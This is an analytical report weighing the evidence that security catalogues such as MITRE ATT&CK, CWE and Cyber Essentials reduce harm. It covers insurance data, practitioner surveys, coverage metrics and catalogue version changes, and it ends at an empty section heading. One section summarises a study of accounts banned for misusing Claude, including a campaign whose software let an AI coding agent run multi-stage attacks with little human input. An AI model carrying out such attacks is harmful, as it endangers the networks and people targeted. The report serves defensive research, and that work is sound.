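Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, collected 18 studies that linked security controls to harm at real organizations. Eleven came from industry and seven from universities. The two practices most consistently linked to less harm were installing security patches quickly and reducing the attack surface, the parts of a system that outsiders can reach, for example by closing unneeded network ports. Woods and Seymour do not discuss the use of an attack catalogue as a control.

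The insurance broker Marsh McLennan, in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, produced some of the most detailed figures. It matched organizations' answers to a long security questionnaire with a year of US insurance records, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question it calculated a "signal strength":

signal strength = (chance of a cyber event if the answer was no) / (chance of a cyber event if the answer was yes)

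A cyber event was either a paid claim or a notice to the insurer that led to no insured loss. The table shows some of these results alongside two others from Woods and Seymour's review. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone.

| Comparison | Measured by | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations without and with automatic enforcement of secure settings (hardening) | Marsh McLennan | 5.58 times as likely to have a cyber event |
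| Organizations without and with central control of administrator rights on each computer | Marsh McLennan | 2.92 times as likely |
| Organizations without and with a target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | Marsh McLennan | 2.19 times as likely |
| Organizations without and with MFA for remote logins, administrators and critical data | Marsh McLennan | 1.44 times as likely |
| Organizations with and without software that its maker no longer supports | Coalition, an insurer | 3.69 times as likely to make a claim |
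| Individual Microsoft accounts with and without MFA | Microsoft | 99% lower risk of compromise with MFA |

The result for hardening is less impressive than it looks, because 96% of the organizations already did it. A sample of 1,000 would include 960 that did and 40 that did not. If 2% of the 960 had a cyber event, a ratio of 5.58 would mean a rate of about 11% among the 40, which is four or five events. Marsh McLennan also considered each control in isolation, and an organization that skips something 96% of its peers do probably neglects other things too.

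The results for MFA show that such comparisons can mislead. Organizations that required MFA for administrator accounts had slightly more cyber events than those that didn't, with a signal strength of 0.85. Marsh McLennan concluded that the control had no discernible effect by itself. A second login step is unlikely to help an intruder, but organizations that expect attacks, or have already suffered one, may be quicker to adopt it.

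Another study in Woods and Seymour's review has the opposite problem. Among organizations hit by ransomware, 69% of those with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA does not restore encrypted files. Woods and Seymour suggest that the organizations using it had better security in general, which also helped them recover.

An organization's size can predict abuse of its network better than its defenses do. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

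In *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (2021), Woods and Böhme warn that simple statistical relationships between security and harm lead to spurious results, and conclude that the evidence available then could not show which measures reduce harm. Woods and Seymour are more optimistic because they looked for rankings that recur across studies and make technical sense. Both are affiliated with Coalition, whose data they use, but the practices they rank highest are hard to sell as products. Their exact ratios are less reliable, but their case for patching is convincing because several insurance and scanning companies found the same link and an attacker can't exploit a flaw that a patch has removed.

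Two years later, Marsh reported smaller effects in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Organizations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Each additional 25% of computers running endpoint detection and response software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a breach would be about a third less likely with the software on all computers than on none. Computer Weekly cautions against comparing these results directly with the earlier ones.

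According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), Marsh also found that organizations that ran red-team tests had better outcomes, and that log-searching systems helped more when organizations kept refining the rules. MITRE recommends ATT&CK for this kind of work, so the findings are mildly encouraging evidence for the catalogue, but they don't separate tests and rules based on ATT&CK from others.

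An insurer could investigate this fairly cheaply by adding questions about whether an organization uses ATT&CK, for what purpose and since when. It could then compare claims before and after adoption with claims at similar organizations over the same period. The dates matter because some organizations will adopt ATT&CK in response to a break-in. Without them, ATT&CK use would seem to be associated with more break-ins.

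Woods and Seymour come closest to crediting a catalogue when they discuss patching. They argue that patching may be so effective partly because the US government supports the CVE List and CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used. Only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited, so an order to patch everything would waste most of the effort. The argument is plausible, but none of the studies they reviewed compared organizations that used these lists with organizations that didn't.

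It also doesn't carry over easily to catalogues of attack methods. Administrators can usually patch a flaw listed in the CISA catalogue, but the misuse of PowerShell, which ATT&CK lists, has no equally obvious fix because administrators need PowerShell for their own work.

### The Cyber Essentials scheme

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, is a short checklist of defenses. Organizations must meet requirements for firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and security updates. For the basic certificate, they assess themselves and an outside body reviews their answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

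The *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), carried out for the government by Pye Tait Consulting, surveyed 606 organizations with current or lapsed certificates and 516 that had never had one. It did not try to measure the scheme's effect on successful attacks, which are infrequent and underreported, so its evidence is largely opinion. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But among the 315 that answered a question about using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

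The certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without certification. If they were right, certification itself changed little, though Pye Tait Consulting suspects they were somewhat overconfident. The sample may not be typical. The certifying bodies passed the survey on to their own customers, so their response rate is unknown, and only 6% of the uncertified organizations contacted by phone took part.

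Supporters of the scheme usually cite insurance data instead. Pye Tait Consulting quotes a figure from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, that certified organizations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. The UK government presented this as proof that the scheme works.

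The figure may still reflect which organizations get certified, since careful ones are more likely to apply and to pass. The free policy also covers only up to £25,000 for organizations with a turnover under £20 million, and some of those surveyed already had larger policies, which they might use instead. These two effects would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap, so the controls probably help, but by less than 92%.

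Pye Tait Consulting also cites research in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. Woods and Seymour explain that a similar result of 98.5% overstates the protection because the researchers picked vulnerabilities at random and applied them to four imaginary companies assumed to install patches on time. In practice, companies often patch late, and attackers choose the vulnerabilities that give them the best return for their effort.

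National attack figures can't show whether the scheme worked. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that UK cyberattacks were at record highs ten years after the launch, but also that fewer than 1% of eligible organizations held a certificate. At that level of uptake, even a very effective scheme would hardly have affected the national total.

If Cyber Essentials works, it is evidence that a short list of basic defenses helps when someone outside the organization checks them. ATT&CK is much longer, and an organization that reads it still has to decide which defenses to adopt.

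### SQL injection, cross-site scripting and memory errors

If listing mistakes helps programmers avoid them, the listed mistakes should become less common over time. MITRE's annual Top 25 ranks CWE weaknesses by how often they appear in CVE records and how severe the resulting flaws are. The ranks below come from MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* and its 2025 edition, except the 2025 rank for out-of-bounds writes, which comes from SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

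| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SQL injection | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The two web weaknesses persist. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the 2025 data contained over 3,000 more records of cross-site scripting and almost 1,000 more of SQL injection than the previous year's data.

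The organizations that publish CVE records also supplied a CWE label for 67% of them, up from 53% a year earlier, so higher counts don't mean programmers were making these mistakes more often. The total number of labels across the Top 25 entries rose by about 43%, which makes an increase in any one entry unsurprising. The counts also aren't adjusted for how much new software people wrote.

Only out-of-bounds writes fell in the ranking. Perhaps the list warned programmers about them, or perhaps more programmers now use languages such as Rust and Java, which prevent most of these errors automatically. But MITRE also changed its method in 2025. It used to merge many specific weaknesses into broader ones from a simplified set of 130, and it now counts the original labels. For example, improper privilege management, a broad weakness, had 219 records in the 2025 data but would have had 633 if MITRE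 had included all its subtypes. SecurityWeek reports that buffer overflows entered the Top 25 in the same year, and many of these are out-of-bounds writes under a more specific name. Memory errors may therefore have declined much less than the ranking suggests, if at all.

OWASP's list of web risks is no easier to compare over time, because OWASP merged cross-site scripting into its injection category in 2021.

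SQL injection suggests that a list of weaknesses isn't enough, even when it includes a remedy as dependable as parameterized queries. Programmers still have to know about the remedy and choose to use it. A framework that uses parameterized queries by default also protects code written by people who have never heard of CWE.

To separate the effect of the lists from the effect of safer defaults, researchers could compare new code in a memory-safe language with new code in C or C++ at the same company, where all programmers would have the same access to CWE. If memory errors fell only in the safer language, the language would explain the drop. If they also fell in the C or C++ code after the company began training its programmers with CWE, the list might explain part of it. Researchers can't make this comparison with the Top 25, because it doesn't record which language or framework each flaw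 came from.

A weakness's rank also does not show how much attackers use it. In the 2024 list, cross-site scripting ranked first but had only three flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, while out-of-bounds writes had 18.

### Counting the techniques that attackers use

Catalogues give researchers a standard set of categories for counting attacks, even if they don't reduce harm directly. The Sightings Ecosystem, a project of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, collects anonymous records of ATT&CK techniques that organizations have detected in real attacks. It aims to find out which techniques an organization realistically needs to defend against. The project's first report covered more than six million sightings between April 2019 and July 2021, according to ChannelE2E.

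In that first set of data, the 15 most common techniques accounted for 90% of sightings. The Center reports in *Key Results* that they accounted for 82% in the second set, which covers August 2021 to September 2023. This is a strong argument against treating all techniques as equally important. A company with rules for only those 15 would cover about 8% of the 191 techniques in the 2022 edition of ATT&CK.

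The Center also looked for detection rules that help with several of these techniques at once. *Defenses in Summary* identifies a public rule that flags a quick series of suspicious commands and can detect six of the 15. A small security team could reasonably adopt this rule first, although the Center offers its recommendations only as a starting point.

Sightings omit techniques that nobody can detect. Most of the data also came from Windows computers and from activity with an ordinary user's rights, so it provides little evidence about cloud systems or intruders who have gained administrator rights. A rare technique can do more damage than a common one. The fall from 90% to 82% might mean that attackers' methods had become more varied, but a change in who contributed data could also have caused it.

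Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 major industry sources and found that 36% of techniques and 85% of sub-techniques appeared in none of them. Some of these may be obsolete or very rare, but others are probably hard to see. Companies that manage security or respond to incidents for clients reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automated data or public information.

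### Anthropic's map of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used ATT&CK to study how attackers misuse AI. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched the actions to ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 observations covered 482 sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in the edition of ATT&CK they used.

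Attackers mostly used Claude to prepare. Of the accounts, 69% used it to develop tools, usually malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The categories stayed the same all year, so the researchers could also look for changes. In the second half, they saw less tool development and phishing, and more searching for user accounts on networks the attacker had already entered.

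They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27), explaining about 7% of the variation in scores.

One spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. It stood out for the software its operators had built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software let the agent carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide what to do next.

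Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK cannot record this. A remote login, for example, gets the same label whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. No entry covers an AI system that runs a whole attack, adapts in real time or acts without human intervention. They want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing techniques, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

Their data are less useful for judging how complete ATT&CK is in other respects. They chose these 832 accounts because there was enough detail to map them, so it isn't surprising that every observation fitted somewhere. They also saw only what attackers asked Claude to do, not everything that happened on the victims' networks. Anthropic's own risk score gives extra weight to activities such as lateral movement, which may partly explain why accounts that used Claude for this scored about ten points above average.

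The project is nevertheless one of the clearer cases of a catalogue changing what a defender does. Anthropic says it used the results to update its classifiers for detecting high-risk users and to monitor more of the techniques those users favor. It hasn't reported whether these changes stopped more attacks. Anthropic is also developing ways to detect the autonomous behavior that ATT&CK leaves out.

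## Surveys and interviews with practitioners

Incident and insurance records rarely show who uses ATT&CK, but surveys and interviews can establish how many organizations use it, what they use it for and whether they like it. Surveys and interviews are much weaker evidence that ATT&CK stops attacks, because people can't report intrusions they didn't notice.

### The Berkeley and McAfee survey

In 2020, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the security company McAfee surveyed 325 companies with at least 1,000 employees in the US, the UK and Australia. According to McAfee, the respondents ranged from heads of security to analysts in security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks. Basra and Kaushik, two Berkeley graduate students, wrote the report and also interviewed security professionals.

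The survey questions covered ATT&CK's matrices, which list techniques in columns by tactic. The table combines figures from McAfee's announcement, Security Magazine, Computer Weekly's *CISOs struggle to keep up with MITRE ATT&CK framework* and TechTarget's *Mitre ATT&CK: How it has evolved and grown*.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Used at least one ATT&CK matrix | 81% |
| Used both the main company matrix and the cloud matrix | 63% |
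| Used ATT&CK to find gaps in their security products | 57% |
| Used ATT&CK to work out which threats they faced | 54% |
| Thought the cloud matrix would improve their cloud security | 87% |
| Were highly confident that their products would detect the listed techniques | 49% |
| Named poor compatibility with their security products as the greatest challenge | 45% |
| Found it hard to match events to tactics and techniques | 43% |
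| Had enough experience with ATT&CK to automate their response to attacks | 19% |

People in these jobs usually know whether their company uses ATT&CK, so the first figure is probably about right for large companies in 2020. If the researchers had picked the 325 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. A bigger risk is that people who already used ATT&CK were more willing to answer questions about it. The figures are also six years old and leave out small companies.

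Computer Weekly's *What are the challenges associated with the MITRE ATT&CK framework?* reports that 91% of companies used ATT&CK to tag events from cloud security products, but fewer than half automated the changes to security policy that should follow. The 91% is presumably a share of the 81% who used ATT&CK at all, which would make it about 74% of all companies surveyed. ATT&CK had clearly become a common language at the companies that used it. There is less sign that the labels led them to change their defenses, though some may have made the changes by hand.

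The 87% figure is a prediction about cloud security, not a report of fewer break-ins. It shows that people valued the catalogue, but participants in the air traffic and banking experiments also liked aids that didn't measurably improve their work. The confidence figure is no more reliable. Almost half of the respondents were highly confident in their products, but none of the three commercial products in the later audit had rules for more than 55% of ATT&CK's techniques. Some respondents may have had several products that covered each other's gaps, but they couldn't know that without testing the products.

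In response to a separate question, 81% said they encountered the techniques in the cloud matrix at least once a year. The other 19% may have had no such attacks or missed them.

McAfee sold cloud security products, so it had a commercial interest in which obstacles the survey found. Sekhar Sarukkai, a McAfee vice president, told TechTarget that the biggest problem was tools that didn't support ATT&CK, which forced staff to match events to techniques by hand. MITRE's Adam Pennington thought the biggest problem was that people felt overwhelmed when they tried to assess themselves against all 156 techniques at once. Compatible tools would automate the matching, but teams would still have to decide which gaps matter.

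### Choosing the right label

CISA cited the survey in June 2021, in a guide to labeling attacks with ATT&CK. MITRE had already published its own advice in *Getting Started with ATT&CK* (2019), where Pennington, Applebaum and colleagues tell analysts to identify the attacker's behavior, work out its goal and only then look for a technique. They also recommend comparing the result with another analyst's, and mention that people on MITRE's ATT&CK team interpret behavior differently all the time.

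Beginners find labeling especially hard. *How Hard Is It to Speak ATT&CK?* (Savchenko, 2025) describes exercises in which three classes of 23, 13 and 8 computer science students reconstructed attacks from the digital traces the attacks left. The students recognized about 80% of the attackers' procedures but got the technique wrong about two-thirds of the time. If that error rate applies to the procedures they recognized, they noticed and correctly labeled only about 27% of all procedures.

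One of Savchenko's examples is a PowerShell command that lists the network drives connected to a computer. ATT&CK has separate techniques for discovering shared network folders, network connections and network services, so a student could easily choose the wrong one. Some answers marked wrong may also have been reasonable, as the vendors' conflicting labels often were. And a student who notices the command gives defenders something to investigate, whichever label the student chooses.

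Savchenko's university, Friedrich-Alexander University Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU), has designed a larger study for professionals. FAU's *Study survey* gives them a passage from an incident report and asks which technique applies and how confident they are, from 1 to 5. This is more informative than asking whether labeling is difficult, because the researchers can check whether confident people agree. Another part asks how specific a label has to be for the person's job.

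The right level of detail probably also depends on the user's experience, judging by the earlier air traffic experiments. An expert checking for omissions can use a short, general entry as a reminder. A novice needs enough detail to act on, but each extra entry makes the catalogue harder to navigate, which was the novices' main worry in those experiments.

### Threat hunters and other security staff

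Practitioners who share a vocabulary may still work in different ways. For *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes*, Maxam and Davis (2024) interviewed 11 threat hunters associated with the US Department of Homeland Security for about an hour each. Threat hunters look for intruders that other defenses have missed, which is one of the uses MITRE recommends for ATT&CK. The hunters' processes differed from one another and from those in the published literature. A hunter with a list of techniques to look for still has to decide where to start, when to stop and what to do about an ambiguous result.

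The hunters' two most common problems were judging how skilled a threat hunter is and building and maintaining automated tools. The first may help explain the appeal of technique coverage, because a manager who can't judge hunters' skill may welcome a percentage score, even if it measures something else. Maxam and Davis recommend better planning, more automation and apprenticeships for new staff. Apprenticeships seem a sensible complement to a catalogue, because an experienced colleague can explain which odd events are normal on a particular network.

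*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners about AI tools. All had experience with language models, and they brainstormed and drew flowcharts on a shared online board. The paper lists four earlier interview studies of AI tools in SOCs, with 6 to 21 participants each. Samples this small can show how people work but not how common each way of working is.

The flowchart method would suit ATT&CK well. Staff could mark the points in an investigation where they consult the catalogue, then explain what they would have done without it. Jiang and colleagues found that researchers evaluated ATT&CK more often through experiments and case studies than through interviews and surveys. The interviews and surveys often asked experts to score a proposed method. These scores are poor evidence of whether or how analysts use ATT&CK during a busy shift.

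### Western Australia's self-assessment checklist

The government of Western Australia has turned part of ATT&CK into a checklist. The WA Cyber Security Unit's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)* lists seven kinds of data that organizations should collect first, including records of user accounts, running programs, files and network traffic. Each organization's security team then calculates what share of its accounts, mailboxes, computers and other assets it can search, normally over the past 12 months. If eight out of ten laptops provide the necessary logs, the score for that item is 80%.

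This design prevents some kinds of box-ticking. The score counts assets instead of techniques, so a team can't raise it by writing useless alerts or putting ATT&CK numbers on old rules. The unit also provides ready-made searches that count how many computers have sent various logs in the past week, so the team can check its impressions against data. The unit ranks the items by return on investment, starting with sign-ins and email, which helps a small team decide what to do first.

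But the score mainly shows whether analysts could look for an attack, not whether they would detect one. A company could get 100% without any detection rules or anyone reading the logs. The unit advises organizations to use tools that run rules regularly, and it links to collections such as Sigma, but the checklist doesn't score the rules or include a test attack. Organizations also score themselves, so a laptop they have forgotten about won't lower the score.

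The items are less about attackers' behavior than the title suggests. Most are about whether the team can search for an IP address, a domain name, a file hash or a similar trace. These traces are near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid because attackers can easily change them. Searching for them is useful when another victim shares the traces of a recent attack, and the unit notes that threat hunters rely heavily on this data.

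The WA Cyber Security Unit describes its baselines as self-assessment checklists and has a separate baseline for security operations, so it may not have meant this one to test detection. But a manager could easily read "80% detection coverage" as a promise to detect four attacks in five. The unit also expects outside service providers to report their detection coverage every month, so they have a reason to care about the number.

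### MITRE's advice on using ATT&CK

MITRE's guide for beginners also starts with the data an organization collects, but it then explains how to test detection rules. Pennington and colleagues suggest running a public rule and filtering out as many false alarms as possible. They advise analysts who write their own rules to imitate the attack and check that the rule still detects it. For more advanced teams, they recommend having a red team try to get past the rule, an exercise called purple teaming.

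In the guide's example, defenders detect a password-stealing program by its file name, so the red team renames the file. The defenders then look for how the program reads the memory of the Windows login process, and the red team changes that too. The defenders learn from each round which part of their rule an attacker could easily avoid. The Western Australian checklist lacks this kind of test against an adaptive attacker.

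The guide also advises small teams against starting with a color-coded chart of the whole matrix, because this is more likely to burn them out than make them enthusiastic. It recommends that they choose one technique, improve their detection of it, and then move on to another. Later, they can keep a running record of their coverage and spot-check it with simulated attacks.

However, the first exercise in the guide can itself lead a team to overstate its coverage. The team checks whether its existing rules would detect the misuse of Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling one computer from another. An alert on all internal traffic through Remote Desktop's port counts as such a rule. In a company whose IT staff use the feature every day, this alert would be about as helpful as one for every use of ipconfig, but the team would still record the technique as covered. The guide introduces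 grades of confidence (low, some and high) only at the next level.

Strom and colleagues let each organization define coverage, including whether collecting the data is enough, how many rules a technique needs and whether preventive measures count. They ask that anyone who claims coverage be able to explain which procedures it includes. This flexibility makes sense within one company, but two companies' percentages aren't comparable unless both explain how they calculated them.

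In their talk *MITRE ATT&CK: The Play at Home Edition* (2019), Nickels and Kovar, of MITRE and Splunk, also warn against using ATT&CK carelessly. They describe an invented company, Frothly, whose staff look up the hacking group that worries them most, write rules to detect its techniques and run tests, which the rules pass. Intruders still break in, using an email attachment and PowerShell. The speakers blame shallow testing, a false sense of security and too many alerts. They recommend coloring the ATT&CK chart by confidence in each detection and having the red team work directly with the defenders.

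The consulting firm Forrester gave similar advice in *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*. It warned teams against ticking off each technique they have shown they can detect, because a single action is rarely enough to identify an attack. The same action usually has legitimate uses too, since the system's designers would have left out or patched an operation that had only malicious ones.

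These warnings don't seem to have ended the habit. Feffer, who leads detection engineering at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, wrote in September 2026 that a security team asked about its ATT&CK coverage is still likely to answer with a heatmap, a chart that shows covered techniques in green. A heatmap is easy to explain to a manager, whereas purple teaming takes the time of two skilled teams and may show that some techniques marked green aren't covered.

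## The maintenance record: versions, granularity and mitigation links

The share of techniques marked as covered on an ATT&CK heatmap depends partly on which edition the team used. In the 2022 audit, Carbon Black had rules for 105 of 191 techniques, or 55%. Rules for 105 techniques would cover only 46% of the 227 in the October 2026 edition. New attacks account for some of the growth, but MITRE also splits, merges and renames entries. Its change records are useful evidence about how to design an attack catalogue because they show which decisions MITRE later revised and how much work the revisions created for users.

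### Releases and withdrawn entries

MITRE's *Version History* lists 19 numbered releases of ATT&CK between January 2018 and April 2026, and version 20 followed on October 13, 2026. Since October 2020, MITRE has published a numbered release every April and October, with smaller corrections in between. It also keeps copies of the website from version 3 onward, so readers can check what a label meant when an analyst applied it.

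Every entry also has its own version number. According to Strom and colleagues, a change in the first digit, such as from 1.2 to 2.0, means MITRE has altered the entry's name or scope. A change from 1.2 to 1.3 means a smaller edit, such as a new example or reference. A company can ignore most of the smaller edits, but it should check its labels after a change of scope.

MITRE withdraws most unwanted entries by either revoking or deprecating them. When it revokes an entry, it names another as the replacement, so software can in principle update the old label automatically. Deprecated entries have no replacement, so someone has to decide what to do with the old label. They disappear from the main chart but stay in the data files, and MITRE occasionally restores one. In version 18, it restored a technique for abusing the accessibility features of mobile phones, which had last appeared in version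 6.

With each recent release, MITRE has published a list of changes for people to read and a JSON version that programs can process. A security vendor can compare the JSON version with its customers' rules and flag the labels that need attention.

### The split of Defense Evasion

Version 19 of ATT&CK, dated April 28, 2026, shows how much trouble a change of scope can cause. In that version, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion (TA0005), which covered both hiding from security tools and disabling them, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Defense Evasion had been the largest tactic on MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), a chart of the catalogue, with 42 techniques.

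The distinction is useful because an intruder who disguises malware as an ordinary program leaves the antivirus software running, so it may still catch the intruder's next step. Switching the software off prevents later alerts as well. MITRE defines Defense Impairment as breaking security tools so that defenders can't see what is happening or can't trust what they see.

MITRE gave Defense Evasion's old identifier, TA0005, to Stealth, and a new one, TA0112, to Defense Impairment. A dashboard that counts alerts labeled TA0005 still runs, but it now counts a narrower set of behavior. Elastic's customer guide, *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, explains that each alert keeps the labels its rule had when the alert was created, so relabeling a rule affects only new alerts. A search for TA0005 can therefore return older Defense Evasion alerts mixed with newer Stealth alerts.

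Suppose that a company gets 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month. Of these, 60 are about hiding, 35 are about disabled defenses, and five involve techniques that MITRE moved to other tactics. If attackers do exactly the same things the following month, after the company has relabeled its rules, its dashboards would show these totals:

| What the dashboard counts (invented figures) | Month before | Month after |
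|---|---|---|
| Alerts with the identifier TA0005 | 100 | 60 |
| Alerts with the name "Defense Evasion" | 100 | 0 |
| Alerts with either TA0005 or TA0112 | 100 | 95 |

A manager might attribute a drop from 100 to 60 on a chart to better security. If MITRE had retired TA0005 altogether, old dashboards would have dropped to zero, and someone would soon have noticed that they had failed. Elastic suggests searching for both identifiers to cover the old alerts and the new Defense Impairment ones, which in this example gives a count close to the old total.

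The same problem affects at least one technique, T1211. MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Evasion*, an older copy of its entry, covers attackers who exploit flaws in security software to disable it or get around it. T1211 is now called Exploitation for Stealth, and version 19 has a separate technique, T1687, called Exploitation for Defense Impairment. The number T1211 in a 2024 incident report therefore doesn't show whether the attacker hid from the security software or disabled it.

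The new boundary isn't entirely clear either. MITRE defines Stealth as concealment that leaves security controls and monitoring intact, but its description of T1211 includes suppressing logs. Careful analysts could still disagree about how to classify an attack that suppresses logs.

Elastic updated the labels on its own rules automatically, but customers have to relabel any rules they wrote themselves. Some labels can simply be replaced. For example, Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques all became Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). For other rules, customers have to decide whether the behavior hides activity or disables defenses, and Elastic advises them to compare MITRE's descriptions first. A company with 200 affected rules that spent five minutes on each would need about 17 hours. That is manageable, but it wouldn't change what the rules detect. Vendors already labeled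 similar rules differently under the old tactics, and the inconsistency will probably grow as each customer makes these decisions separately.

Version 20 should be easier for users because MITRE mostly added material. The additions include techniques that involve AI and records of attacks on US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The release notes list no revoked techniques for company networks. Adding a technique lowers coverage percentages a little, but it doesn't change the meaning of existing labels.

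### CAPEC's last release

CAPEC has grown much more slowly. MITRE's *News & Events* pages for 2014 and 2020 list 463 attack patterns in July 2014 and 527 in December 2020. Version 3.9 brought the total to 559 on January 24, 2023. MITRE's *CAPEC List Version 3.9* still lists it as the latest version, although ATT&CK has had eight numbered releases since then. MITRE has also kept updating CWE, the related catalogue of weaknesses, with four releases between July 2024 and September 2025.

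A long pause does less damage to CAPEC than it would to ATT&CK, because SQL injection works much as it did in 2007, whereas the behavior of particular hacking groups changes constantly. Even before the pause, CAPEC's editors spent more effort revising old patterns than adding new ones. MITRE's *News & Events* (2023) records that version 3.7 revised 160 patterns and added none, and version 3.9 revised 56 and added four.

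CAPEC's links to other catalogues are more likely to go out of date. MITRE last matched CAPEC to ATT&CK in CAPEC version 3.9, using ATT&CK version 12. Any CAPEC pattern that links to T1562, for example, now leads to an entry that MITRE has revoked. A reader also can't tell whether an old pattern is unchanged because it is still accurate or because nobody has checked it. MITRE could solve that with little effort by listing the date of each entry's last review, even when the review changed nothing.

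### Sub-techniques and the level of detail

MITRE made its largest change to ATT&CK's granularity in 2020, when it added sub-techniques. According to Strom and colleagues, some techniques had become very broad while others described one specific behavior, and the catalogue had grown so large that the purpose of some entries was hard to understand. The imbalance also distorted measures of technique coverage, which count a broad entry and a narrow one equally. MITRE wanted a manageable number of techniques at a similar level of detail, with sub-techniques for the specifics.

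Each sub-technique belongs to only one technique, even if it would fit under several, because MITRE thought multiple parents would be too complicated to maintain. Version 20 has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, about two per technique, but the sub-techniques are unevenly spread. Exploit Public-Facing Application, the technique in the MOVEit case, has none. Hide Artifacts has 14, ranging from hidden user accounts to email rules that conceal incoming messages.

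A team can therefore get very different scores for the same work, depending on whether it counts techniques or sub-techniques. If its only detection rule for Hide Artifacts looks for suspicious email rules, the team covers the technique but only one of its 14 sub-techniques. Neither score measures implementation coverage, which is how many ways of creating such an email rule the team would detect.

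Sub-techniques have only partly solved the problem. Pennington thought 156 techniques were already overwhelming users, and there are now 46% more. Vendors and industry reports also make little use of sub-techniques. Incident reports may often lack the detail needed to choose one, in which case MITRE itself uses the broader technique.

A technique's page also lists the mitigations for all its sub-techniques. This saves readers from opening 14 separate pages, but anyone who reads only the main page might think a defense works against the whole technique when it helps against just one sub-technique.

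Changing the level of detail later also takes a lot of work. In version 19, MITRE added sub-techniques to its separate ATT&CK catalogue for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power stations. The separate techniques Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials became sub-techniques of a new technique called Insecure Credentials. MITRE revoked nine old entries, so users had to relabel behavior that had not changed. A new catalogue could avoid some of this work by having two levels from the start, even if many top-level entries have nothing under them at first.

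### From detection notes to detection strategies

Before version 18 of ATT&CK, each technique had a short note on how to detect it. In October 2025, MITRE replaced these notes with detection strategies and analytics. A strategy is a high-level approach to detecting a technique, while an analytic gives the detection logic for a particular platform, such as Windows or Linux (Kovacs, 2025, *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*).

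| ATT&CK for company networks | Version 18 (October 2025) | Version 19 (April 2026) | Version 20 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 691 | 697 | 706 |
| Detection strategies | 691 | 697 | 703 |
| Analytics | 1,739 | 1,758 | 1,770 |
| Mitigations | 44 | 44 | 44 |

In *From Text to Telemetry*, a Google employee with the username ipninichuck (2025) wrote that every analyst read the old notes but no engineer could easily use them. Each analytic now has its own version number, so an engineer can see that the advice for a platform has changed without comparing two editions of a paragraph.

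MITRE gives more advice on prevention than the gap between 703 detection strategies and 44 mitigations suggests. A mitigation is a broad class of defense, such as Data Backup or Network Segmentation, and MITRE can attach it to many techniques, with a note on how it applies to each. The strategies seem to be written for individual entries, since versions 18 and 19 each had exactly as many strategies as techniques and sub-techniques combined. Still, the list of mitigations has hardly grown since March 2020, when it had 41, and none is as specific as an analytic for Windows.

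The audit of vendors' rules found many techniques that defenders can't detect reliably, but readers may assume that defenders can detect them all if every entry has a detection strategy. MITRE's policy for the old notes was to say when detection might not be possible. A strategy can include the same warning, but a program that only counts strategies would miss it.

The number of analytics is a poor measure of progress too. In the industrial catalogue, analytics rose from 96 to 302 between versions 19 and 20, while strategies rose only from 97 to 106. MITRE had added details about platforms and equipment to the strategies, so much of the increase probably came from dividing the advice more finely. A better test would be to give one group of engineers the old notes and a similar group the new analytics, then run the same attacks against the rules each group writes.

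### Links from attacks to security controls

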